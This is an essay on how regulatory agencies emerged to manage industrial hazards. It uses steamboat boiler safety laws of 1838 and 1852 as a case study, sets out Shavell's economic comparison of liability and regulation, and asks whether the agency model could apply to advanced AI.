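# Regulatory agencies as a way to manage industrial risk, and whether the model suits advanced AI

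## What a regulatory agency is and what came before it

A regulatory agency is a standing public body that a legislature creates by law to make, apply and enforce rules for a defined industry or hazard. Examples include Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Between the 1830s and the 1970s, both countries moved much of the control of dangerous technology from courts and legislatures to such agencies. Some people thinking about how to govern advanced AI want an agency for it too. Whether the model would fit depends partly on what the earlier agencies could do that courts and legislatures could not, and on how well they did it.

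### What an agency does

A regulatory agency writes rules, licenses firms or products, inspects premises, investigates accidents and decides individual cases. Its permanent staff do this work continuously within one field. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, has an unusually full set of powers. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court described the FTC as a body that issues rules with the force of law, investigates businesses, hears cases in-house and sues in federal court, all under some 80 statutes.

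Many agencies have had far less power. Under the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book), a British railway inspector could examine a line and inquire into an accident but had no "powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Inspectors of that period usually didn't punish anyone themselves. Perri 6 and Eva Heims found in *The Board of Trade and the regulatory state* (2024) that the ministries they worked for typically had to refer offenders to the courts.

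The legislature delegates the power to write rules by setting an aim in a statute and leaving the agency to fill in or revise the details. The agency then issues general rules through a procedure called rulemaking. Strauss (2021), in *How the Administrative State Got to This Challenging Place*, calls such rules secondary legislation, because a valid one has the force of a statute although no legislature voted on it. In one of Strauss's examples, from the early twentieth century, Congress let the Secretary of Agriculture make regulations for the national forests, and the Secretary used the power to control sheep grazing. The Supreme Court upheld both the delegation and criminal enforcement of the grazing rule. American judges had long accepted such delegations, provided the statute contained standards clear enough for a court to test the rule against.

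Adjudication means deciding a particular case. Courts do it, and so do agencies when they grant a licence or fine a firm. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), a 1946 statute that still governs US federal agencies, separates rulemaking, which produces statements with future effect, from adjudication, which produces orders and includes licensing. In practice the two overlap. British railway inspectors of the 1840s to 1860s had no general power to legislate, but they followed their predecessors' reasoning when they approved new lines, and according to 6 and Heims, those decisions in effect became administrative law.

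The 1946 definition of "agency" is also much broader than the one used here. It covers every authority of the US government, including pension offices, except Congress, the courts and a few special cases such as military commissions. This difference explains much of the disagreement among historians about when agencies began.

### Courts and legislatures beside an agency

A court decides disputes between parties. It waits for someone to bring a case, hears the evidence the parties present, and rules mostly on harm that has already happened. A legislature is a representative assembly that makes general law. Its members deal with every subject from taxation to war, and they must pass a new statute to change a safety requirement set by an earlier one.

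Strauss thinks Congress and the courts were both badly placed to deal with new industrial hazards. Congress could not foresee the hazards or legislate quickly and in enough detail to control them, and judges looked at past events with the assumptions of earlier generations. Some concrete evidence supports at least the claim about Congress. The Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw (2010) showed in *The American Model of Federal Administrative Law* that nineteenth-century congressmen had virtually no staff and spent a huge share of their time on constituents' cases and private bills. Government departments often drafted the statutes for them.

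| | Court | Legislature | Regulatory agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When someone brings a case, mostly after harm | When enough members agree to pass a statute | Continuously, before and after harm |
| What it knows | The evidence the parties present | What members, witnesses and officials supply, on all subjects | One field, through its own inspections, records and specialist staff |
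| How it changes course | Later rulings, case by case | A new or amended statute | A new rule within its delegated powers, or a new line in its decisions |
| Who can remove its members (US federal level) | Congress, by impeachment | Voters, at an election | The president, at will, for agencies that exercise executive power |

The bottom right-hand cell would have been different before June 2026. Congress had set up many agencies as independent commissions, run by several commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court struck down that protection for the FTC and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. It left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Michigan Public's *Supreme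 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) also reports a separate case in which the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in the job while litigation continues.

### How states handled industrial harm before agencies

The main remedy was liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. An injured person enforced it by suing. Before 1900, American courts ruled on industrial accidents, the safety of food and medicines, and the business practices of railroads, according to the economists Glaeser and Shleifer in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001).

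How much protection this gave depended on what the victim had to prove. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English court held a landowner liable for a reservoir that had accidentally flooded the plaintiff's coal mine. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim need only show who caused the harm. Leading American jurists preferred negligence, under which the victim must also show fault. Workers had to prove that the company was negligent, and even then it owed them nothing if they or a co-worker had also been negligent. Judges sometimes also limited how much of the damage a company had to pay for. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a New York court held that a railroad that started a fire was liable for the adjacent house but not for the others that burned, since otherwise it would face claims that "no private fortune could be adequate" to meet.

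Glaeser and Shleifer cite an estimate, by the economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor, that the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average. In about 40% of cases they received nothing. A worker's death therefore cost the employer little in compensation, though the figures don't measure how many deaths a careful employer could have prevented. Glaeser and Shleifer blame rich companies' influence over the courts, exerted through better lawyers, political pressure and bribery. For the bribery they rely heavily on campaigning writers of the period, such as Ida Tarbell and Lincoln Steffens, whose accounts are better evidence that it happened than of how often it did.

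People could sometimes sue before anyone was injured. Judges acted against nuisances such as gunpowder stores and slaughterhouses, on the maxim that people must not use their property in ways that injure others. A neighbour might therefore get a dangerous store closed before it blew up, but somebody still had to notice the danger and pay for the case.

Criminal penalties were a second method. The legislature made some conduct an offence and left prosecutors to bring offenders to court, so enforcement depended on a jury. The clearest early American example comes from trade, not industry. When Thomas Jefferson's government banned most foreign commerce in 1807–09, Massachusetts juries refused to convict people who broke the ban. Juries could also find against the officials who enforced it. Mashaw explains that an official who wrongly seized a ship was personally liable for damages, and that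 the only defence was to have been right. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury Secretary, warned Jefferson that customs collectors would not generally "risk all they are worth in doubtful cases".

Local inspectors were another forerunner, and they are much older than the industrial revolution. The US Food and Drug Administration describes early American laws that required salt meat, fish and flour to be inspected before export, mainly to help foreign sales, and others that covered bread for local buyers. After independence, each state kept passing its own laws, which varied greatly. The differences mattered less while most food stayed near where it was produced, but pressure for federal rules grew as trade between the states expanded after the Civil War. Britain had a similar patchwork. Perri 6 and Eva Heims write that before 1815, excise officials checked the quality of goods while assessing them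 for tax, and that justices of the peace, boroughs and chartered bodies such as the maritime corporation Trinity House each had their own responsibilities, with no ministry overseeing the whole system.

When a disaster or a run of accidents exposed a gap, governments asked for an inquiry. In the 1840s, when Congress wanted to reform its steamboat safety law, it asked the Commissioner of Patents, one of its few scientific officers, for a report on boiler explosions. An inquiry can gather expertise quickly, but once it ends, nobody has the job of checking whether anything changed. Some inquiries, however, led to a permanent body. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, the worst nuclear accident in British history, the government appointed the Fleck Inquiry. According to the website History of Occupational Safety and Health, the inquiry's work led to a 1959 statute that required nuclear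 sites to hold a licence. A new inspectorate assessed the risks and issued the licences.

### Foundings from 1833 to 1974

The dates below are those of the founding law.

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | Factory Inspectorate | |
| 1840 | Railway Inspectorate | |
| 1842 | Mines Inspectorate | |
| 1852 | | Steamboat Inspection Service |
| 1887 | | Interstate Commerce Commission |
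| 1906 | | Food and Drug Administration (so named in 1930) |
| 1913 | | Federal Reserve Board |
| 1914 | | Federal Trade Commission |
| 1959 | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate | |
| 1970 | | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| 1974 | Health and Safety Executive | |

Britain's Factory Inspectorate began with four men responsible for about 3,000 textile mills, according to the Greater Manchester Hazards Centre's *A timeline of health and safety*. Coverage then grew one industry at a time. *Take care* (Jarvis, 2011) dates quarry inspection to 1895 and the first regulation of farm work to 1956. The Health and Safety Executive launched on 1 January 1975 (Health and Safety Executive, 2025) and took over the factory, mines and explosives inspectorates, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*.

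### The dispute over when it began

The American administrative state is conventionally dated to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. Some historians begin with the Civil Service Commission of 1883. The political scientist Theodore Lowi and the historian Morton Keller see no real American administrative state until Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. In *Federal Administration and Administrative Law in the Gilded Age* (2010), Mashaw calls these "big bang" accounts and rejects all of them, arguing that the federal government was an administrative government from the start.

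Mashaw defines administration broadly, as the development and implementation of law and policy by officials whose job it is, whether or not they form a modern bureaucracy. By that definition, the United States had plenty of administration before it had modern regulatory agencies. In 1789 Congress provided for military pensions under whatever regulations the president might direct, and in 1804 it gave land commissioners very broad authority to settle private claims "according to justice and equity". After the Civil War the Bureau of Pensions decided hundreds of thousands of claims. The Post Office could shut a firm out of the mail, which might put it out of business. Several offices published their decisions and treated them as precedents. Mashaw argues that later lawyers missed all this because they looked for administrative law in court rulings and in general statutes covering every agency,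 and the nineteenth century produced very little of either.

Glaeser and Shleifer, by contrast, describe regulatory agencies in the decades after the Civil War as "almost non-existent". Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are counting different things. Pension and land offices handed out money and property, whereas Glaeser and Shleifer are interested in who restrained a railroad or a meat packer. For most industries before 1887, a court did that at the federal level, if anyone did.

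Scholars have a similar argument about Britain. Those who count only agencies at arm's length from ministers tend to date the regulatory state to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s. 6 and Heims reply that a specialist body inside a ministry can do the same work, citing the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways and shipping, which grew from 40 staff in 1840 to about 7,500 in 1914. These figures somewhat overstate the growth in regulation, since by 1914 the Board also ran labour exchanges, but the number of industries it supervised had also grown enormously.

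The starting date also has legal consequences. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor's dissent treated 1887 as the beginning of a settled practice in which Congress protected commissioners from dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, went back to 1789 and found that members of the earliest federal boards were removable at will. *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, accused Roberts of repeating "debunked myths". Mashaw's research is also in tension with the majority's account, because it shows that from early on attorneys general advised presidents that they could not direct officers to whom Congress had given authority by statute. But the power to direct an officer is different from the power to dismiss one, so this evidence does not settle the case.

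The United States had a regulatory agency for a dangerous technology 35 years before the first federal railroad commissioner took office in 1887. Most of Mashaw's examples concern taxes, land and pensions, but the Steamboat Inspection Service of 1852 was a regulatory agency in the narrow sense, with powers to license, make rules and decide cases.

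## Steamboat boilers under courts, then under an agency

Congress tried to make steamboats safer with an 1838 law that relied mainly on lawsuits and prosecutions, backed by a weak inspection system. In 1852 it passed another law that gave the job to a body of specialist inspectors. The boats and rivers were much the same under both laws, so the case allows a rough comparison of how courts and an agency handled the same hazard.

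### Why boilers burst

A typical steamboat on the Mississippi and its tributaries, known as the western rivers, had a simple high-pressure engine and up to seven boilers. Each boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A fire burned at one end, and two flues carried the hot gases through the water inside.

Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that the pumps feeding the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires going anyway, because building up steam again would have taken time. The water could then boil down far enough for the fire to weaken the exposed metal. A pump that kept working while the boat was docked, which boatmen called the "doctor", came into wide use only in the years just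 before 1852.

Engineers were also in short supply, and some had trained for as little as three months. They knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but they didn't know why.

Scientists were not much better informed. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Another popular theory was that water injected into a very hot boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury afterwards paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Historians consider the payment the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a set of experiments costing $1,500 and led the work from 1831 to 1836, which included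 blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

The experiments disproved both theories. Water did not decompose inside a boiler, and injecting water into hot steam lowered the pressure, with more water lowering it further. The experiments also showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure, which made the boiler's strength worth checking.

Bache turned the results into a draft bill. Its main technical requirements were approved metals, a minimum plate thickness, and a hydrostatic test at three times the normal working pressure (Mashaw 2008, *Administration and “The Democracy”*). In a hydrostatic test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure, so that a weak boiler fails without releasing a cloud of steam. But few people on the rivers read the research. Apart from the version in the Institute's own journal, the report had a print run of 500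 copies.

### The 1838 Act

Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed steamboat laws before Congress did. According to Mashaw, these laws either had little substance or could not be applied to most boats, because the boats travelled between states. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed the first federal safety statute that July but left out almost all of Bache's technical advice.

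Under the new Act, a boat's owner or master asked a federal district judge to appoint an inspector. The U.S. Congress barred people with an interest in making steam engines or boilers from serving as inspectors, but otherwise let the judge decide who was competent. The inspector examined the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and the owner paid him five dollars for each inspection. He had to certify that the boilers were "fit for use", a phrase the Act did not define.

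Congress put more weight on punishment and compensation. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter. In a civil suit, the explosion was prima facie evidence of negligence, so the defendant had to rebut it. On paper, this put injured passengers in a much better position than injured factory workers of the time, who had to prove their employer's fault.

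Even so, passengers brought few suits. Langlois and colleagues say this was mainly because people of the period were reluctant to sue and steamboat owners were typically judgment-proof, meaning they had too little money to pay for the harm they caused. Small partnerships owned most of the boats. In some states, the law may also have prevented families from claiming for a death.

Criminal prosecution did little better. In a report Congress requested in 1848, Commissioner of Patents Edmund Burke counted only 18 federal prosecutions in the Act's first ten years. Eight ended in acquittal or dismissal, and one was still undecided. Nine ended in conviction, but the authorities later reduced or cancelled the penalties in six of those cases. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for what was at most simple carelessness.

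Burke's informants also explained why inspection had failed. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, yet the Act expected one person to judge both. A captain could choose among inspectors in several districts, so inspectors who wanted the five-dollar fee had a reason to be lenient. Some of the Act's few specific rules were mistakes. It required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress passed another statute in 1843 to allow hemp ropes again.

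Burke still preferred liability to an agency. He wanted the government to license engineers, but otherwise he proposed letting heirs sue, making shareholders personally liable for damages, and relying on insurers to demand safer boats. The first two changes might have led to more lawsuits. Relying on insurers looked less promising, because by 1842 they had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions.

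His report probably did more good by spreading the Franklin Institute's research. It included long abstracts of that research, and the government printed 10,000 copies in 1849.

### The 1852 Act and its inspectors

Pressure for a stronger law grew with each disaster. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson while racing another boat. It had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed the new Act 33 days after the disaster. East-coast shipowners tended to oppose it, but many western owners wanted better inspections and supported licensing for engineers.

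The statute that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 had more than 40 sections, against 13 in 1838. It applied to steamboats carrying passengers, and its requirements for boilers were much more exact:

- Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler every year at one and a half times its permitted working pressure.
- The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. That was the limit for a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, and inspectors had to rate weaker boilers lower.
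- Boats needed a reliable water supply to the boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which dealt directly with the danger at the docks.
- Manufacturers had to stamp boiler iron with their name and its quality.

The test was only half as severe as the one Bache had recommended, and Mashaw can find no scientific reason for the change.

Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which they had to renew each year and could lose for negligence. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their knowledge of steam navigation. Below them, each main port had one inspector for hulls and another for boilers, both on fixed salaries. Under the statute, owners still paid between $20 and $35 a year for inspection, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost. The money now went to the Treasury, so an inspector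 no longer earned more by attracting more boats.

Courts kept a role because owners were still liable for injuries caused by known defects or breaches of the Act. But at the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was prima facie evidence of negligence.

The supervising inspectors, meeting as a board, started work before most of the Act took effect. At their first meeting, in October 1852, they divided the country into districts, and within a week they had adopted rules for pilots and inspections. Unsure whether they could standardise passenger limits, they asked the Attorney General, who replied two days later that it would be prudent to do so. The following March, a newspaper reported the first disciplinary decision under the law. After two boats collided in fog on the Ohio, the Cincinnati inspectors suspended the pilots' licences because they had not sounded their bells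 and whistles at least every two minutes, as the board's new rules required.

Mashaw regards all this as recognisably modern regulation. An inspector who refused a licence had to give written reasons, apparently the first such requirement in a federal statute, and the applicant could have a supervising inspector examine the case afresh. The service also worked on a scale that judges appointing occasional inspectors could not have managed. In 1856 it inspected 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

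The board was probably less free of the Treasury than its minutes suggest. Mashaw finds almost no contact with the Treasury Secretary's office in the board's proceedings after 1855 and describes the board as independent in practice. But Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, used the Treasury's correspondence and found that the department was pushing hard for a particular device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard. The guard used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer of an unsafe boiler. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resisted them until they fell out of use in the early 1860s.

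### Did the 1852 Act reduce explosions?

In an influential 1966 article, the historian John G. Burke described steamboat regulation as the moment when Americans overcame their dislike of federal interference in private business. In his account, an unregulated system had failed, and public anger and scientific knowledge together brought in a better one. Mashaw agrees that the law broke new ground but thinks the evidence of serious constitutional resistance is weak. Langlois and colleagues doubt that the unregulated system was failing.

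The inspectors counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. The earlier total came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors found. Even if the earlier total is halved to correct for this, deaths fell by more than half while traffic was growing.

Langlois and colleagues had better data for the western rivers. Denault had corrected the list of accidents using directories of lost vessels and updated other historians' estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Langlois and colleagues could therefore calculate accidents per person-mile (one person travelling one mile). The table averages their yearly rates over selected periods.

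| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1847–51 | 8.8 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

Travel was clearly getting safer before 1852. The paper calls the improvement steady, but most of the fall in this table before the second Act came around 1838, and the explosion rate changed little during the 1840s.

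To separate the effect of the laws from the general trend, they ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. They used one observation for each year from 1825 to 1860. In simplified notation, the model was:

ln(accident rate) = a + b₁ × year + b₂ × ln(average age of fleet) + b₃ × ln(average number of people carried) + b₄ × (1 from 1853 onwards, otherwise 0)

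The last coefficient, b₄, which measures the shift after the 1852 Act, was −1.049 for explosions and −1.755 for deaths. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the percentage change is 100 × (e^b₄ − 1), or about 65% fewer explosions and 83% fewer deaths than the model would otherwise predict. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (calculated from the t-statistics) of roughly 34% to 81% fewer explosions and 42% to 95% fewer deaths.

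The paper also tests a similar variable for the 1838 Act and reports that it was "never significant". It doesn't print the estimate, so readers can't tell whether the effect was close to zero or just hard to measure. The explosion rate more than halved around that time, but inspections were weak and lawsuits were few, so it is hard to see how the Act could have caused much of the drop.

They also projected the trend from before the 1852 Act forward to estimate what would have happened without it. For 1853, the projection was 9.50 explosions per billion person-miles, and the actual rate was 2.18. With that year's traffic, those rates correspond to about 22 explosions and 5. By 1860, the projection had fallen to 3.73, against an actual rate of 2.16, or about 10 explosions against 6. The estimated benefit therefore shrank from 77% to 42% in seven years, because they assumed that boats would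 have kept getting safer without the Act.

Tests with other start dates support the timing of the effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when its start was moved back to 1848 or 1850, and it was significant but weaker when the start was moved to 1854 or 1856. A different statistical model, designed for counts of events, also showed a fall after 1852.

There are still good reasons for caution. The paper is a first draft from 1994 and contains slips. It reports a statistic of 5.31 for one test of whether the two periods differed, but its printed figures give about 3.9. That is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion does not change. A bigger problem is that the data cover only eight years after the Act, with a handful of explosions in each. Other improvements arrived at about the same time, including the doctor pump, clearer glass water gauges and wrought-iron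 boiler ends. The regression does not measure these separately, so it may attribute some of their effect to the Act. But the Act required gauges and a constant water supply, and probably made owners adopt such equipment sooner.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more for safety than regulation did. A critical reviewer of Mashaw's later book, writing in the Claremont Review of Books, agrees, arguing that owners had every reason to prevent explosions and lacked only the knowledge. A U.S. congressional committee had already considered the self-interest argument in 1840 and replied that owners generally ran their boats through agents. An owner might want a safe boat but not be aboard to see the engineer let the boiler water run low.

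The evidence for the research theory is thin. The regression contains no measure of research, so the theory is a historical judgement rather than a result of the regression. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, but explosions continued at a fairly constant rate through the 1840s. Burke's widely distributed report of 1849 is a more plausible cause, but an effect starting in 1850 was not statistically significant. Knowledge may have spread too slowly to show up this way. Research and regulation are also hard to treat as rival explanations, since the 1852 Act made owners apply some of what Bache had found 16 years before.

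The Act very likely reduced explosions, but it is uncertain by how much and unknown which part of it was responsible. Langlois and colleagues favour the pressure tests, while Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors and their power to make rules. Both measures began at the same time, so the accident figures cannot separate their effects.

### The *Sultana* and the 1871 reform

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers who had just left Confederate prison camps. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law-review note written with AI legislation in mind, puts the death toll at over 1,700. That is more deaths than the inspectors had counted for the five years before the 1852 Act. The regression stops in 1860, and an average over the eight years before that is weak evidence about the chance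 of a disaster this large.

The boat was carrying far more people than it was designed for, and one of its boilers was in bad condition. A boilermaker first refused to patch it without a more extensive repair, then gave in under pressure from the crew. Lindsey blames fragmented enforcement, corruption and lax oversight. The 1852 Act let inspectors set passenger limits on longer voyages, but the penalty for exceeding them was the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, payable to anyone who sued, so enforcement partly depended on somebody bringing a case.

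After the disaster, the U.S. Congress ordered extra safety valves, built to the supervising inspectors' specifications and locked so that the crew could not tamper with them. In 1871 it put the inspection service under central control and set uniform qualifications for inspectors. It also required captains and chief mates to hold licences, as engineers and pilots already did.

Lindsey says the 1852 system lacked a central regulatory body, while Mashaw describes an energetic national board. Their accounts differ mostly because they describe different jobs. The board made national rules, but local inspectors applied them, and a district judge and a customs collector helped choose those inspectors. The law required the supervising inspectors to make enforcement uniform "as far as possible", but Mashaw acknowledges that they gave the local boards almost no instructions on running investigations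 or licensing hearings. If a local board failed in its duty, a supervising inspector could only report it to the Treasury Secretary, who decided whether to dismiss anyone. When the Secretary passed on complaints about uneven and lax enforcement, the national board replied that it had already investigated them and found nothing wrong.

Mashaw's evidence also comes largely from the board's own reports and stops before the Civil War, so it would not show how the system coped in 1865. Lindsey is right that control over local inspectors was weak, but the *Sultana* is an imperfect test of how much this mattered, because the histories Lindsey cites also describe a corrupt wartime contracting system that rewarded overloading. A stronger head office might have caught the bad boiler, but it might not have ended the corruption in contracting. Lindsey gives no accident rates for the years after 1871,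 so the benefit of central control remains unmeasured. The arrangement did last, and the Coast Guard, which took over the work permanently in 1946, traces its authority over marine safety to the 1871 Act.

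## Acting before harm occurs: agencies compared with courts

Under the 1838 Act, steamboat owners were liable for explosions, but most had too little money to pay and few passengers sued. Economists who study accident law think both problems are common well beyond steamboats. Liability makes firms careful only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. An agency can require a precaution in advance, even if the firm couldn't pay damages or is unlikely to be sued. But the agency has to know which precautions are worth their cost, whereas a court can often leave the firm to work that out.

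### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. The details in this table come from his related papers.

| Consideration | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm understands its own operations best | The agency has technical knowledge that firms lack |
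| Ability to pay | The firm could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can easily tell who harmed them | The harm is delayed, thinly spread or hard to trace |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | Compliance is easy to check, or there are too many victims for separate lawsuits |

People often know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which favours liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in the back yard, who knows far more than any authority could about whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. Other dangers, such as driving fast past a school or taking explosives through a tunnel, are obvious to everybody. But for many risks to health or the environment, a firm may know less than an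 agency that employs doctors, epidemiologists or ecologists.

Liability has the biggest informational advantage over regulation when it is strict. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, and the firm decides which precautions are worthwhile. Under negligence, the court must also decide how careful the firm should have been, which takes much of the information a regulator needs. Negligence is the more common rule, so in practice courts lose part of this advantage.

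The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape being sued. A dam collapse can easily do more damage than the dam's owner could pay for. A worker with lung cancer may not be able to show whether it came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Sometimes a firm harms a great many people so slightly that suing isn't worthwhile for any of them.

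Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts do nothing until harm occurs, while a government has to pay inspectors every year. But checking that a factory chimney is tall enough costs very little, and an agency can save money by inspecting at random. Lawsuits become more expensive than regulation when pollution affects millions of people and a court would have to measure each person's loss.

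Shavell's 2005 survey also covers how much of a dangerous activity a firm does. Regulators usually control how a firm carries out an activity, but seldom how much of it the firm does. A factory with the required smoke filters still emits some pollution, and it can double its output without paying for the extra harm, whereas strict liability would make it pay.

Shavell tentatively suggested that governments already divide the work roughly as the theory recommends, leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and regulating large hazards to health and the environment. This is weak support for the theory because, as Shavell acknowledged, pressure from interest groups could produce a similar pattern.

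### A firm that could not pay

Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a plant where an accident would do $100 million of harm. The firm is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. For $500,000 a year, it could reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
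| Firm's expected liability | $0.1 million | $0.02 million | $0.08 million |

The precaution would save society $0.8 million a year at a cost of $0.5 million. The firm would save only $0.08 million, because it can lose no more than its $10 million in court, so it does not take the precaution. Under strict liability, it would need assets of at least $62.5 million for the precaution to be worth the cost. If victims had only a 50% chance of bringing a successful case, the precaution would not be worth the cost even to a firm that could pay the full $100 million.

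A negligence rule does slightly better because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so it saves its whole expected liability of $0.1 million. That lowers the required assets to $50 million, still five times what this firm has.

The example assumes that the firm cares only about what it might have to pay. A real firm might also worry about its reputation, and its managers might fear prison. The example also assumes that somebody knows how well the precaution works. If an agency required the precaution and it turned out to reduce the risk only to 0.6%, firms would spend $0.5 million a year to prevent $0.4 million of harm.

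Compulsory insurance is the most obvious way to solve the problem without an agency. If the firm had to insure against the full $100 million, an insurer charging the expected cost would set the premium at $1 million a year without the precaution and $0.2 million with it. The firm would then spend $0.5 million on the precaution to save $0.8 million in premiums. It would be unlikely to buy this much insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover $90 million of losses that it could never suffer.

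But the insurer must be able to see whether the firm is careful. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm no longer risks even its own $10 million. Shavell notes that forbidding liability insurance can then make firms more careful than requiring it. An insurer that does check precautions needs much the same knowledge as a government inspector, and enough money to pay after a disaster. Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage, as they did with steamboat boilers.

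Shavell's survey covers several other remedies:

- **A tax equal to the expected harm.** The firm in the example would pay $1 million a year, or $0.2 million with the precaution. It could afford that, but the government would have to estimate the risk in advance.
- **Minimum assets.** The government could ban firms that are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. This would also keep out some firms whose work was worth the risk.
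- **Liability for a related party.** A parent company or lender that had to pay for the firm's accidents would have a reason to supervise it. The cost is more litigation, and more effort spent working out who might be liable for whom.
- **Criminal penalties.** The threat of prison can influence people who have no money to lose, provided that juries are willing to convict.

### Using liability and regulation together

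A government doesn't have to choose only one method, and Shavell's 1983 model shows why it often shouldn't. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of spending for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A firm that has assets of y and would face a lawsuit with probability q minimises something smaller:

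x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. In the example above, it is $10 million, so the firm behaves as if an accident would do a tenth of the real damage.

The regulator in the model has a different weakness. It knows how harm varies across the industry but can't tell which firms are dangerous, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. Its best choice is the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger. The safest firms then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little.

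Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, where a firm that spends x dollars on care has an e^(−0.1x) chance of an accident. The best single standard is $86.12 of care per firm. The table compares firms that liability influences strongly with firms it influences weakly. The average costs are calculated from Shavell's formula and include both spending on care and expected harm.

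| | Assets of $80,000, 90% chance of a lawsuit | Assets of $60,000, 50% chance of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost with liability alone | $95 | $99 |
| Average cost with a single standard alone | $96 | $96 |
| Best standard when liability also applies | $70 | $86.12 |

When liability works fairly well, the best policy is to keep it and add a lower standard of $70. The standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the prospect of paying damages already leads the others to spend more. When liability is weak, no firm would spend more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing.

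The combination also depends on firms remaining liable after they meet the standard. If compliance protected them from lawsuits, the more dangerous firms would have no reason to do more than the minimum. Shavell writes that, as a general legal principle, compliance does not give this protection.

In this version of the model, firms know their own risks perfectly. Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't. If firms underestimate the danger, liability leaves them too careless even when they could pay for all the harm they cause, and a standard can correct the mistake. Because the model leaves out the cost of running either system, it probably makes adding regulation look somewhat more attractive than it is.

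### Problems with many sides

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts had a more basic limitation. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he defined adjudication by how people take part, which is by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who then decides. This works badly for problems he called polycentric, in which each part of the decision affects the right answer to the other parts.

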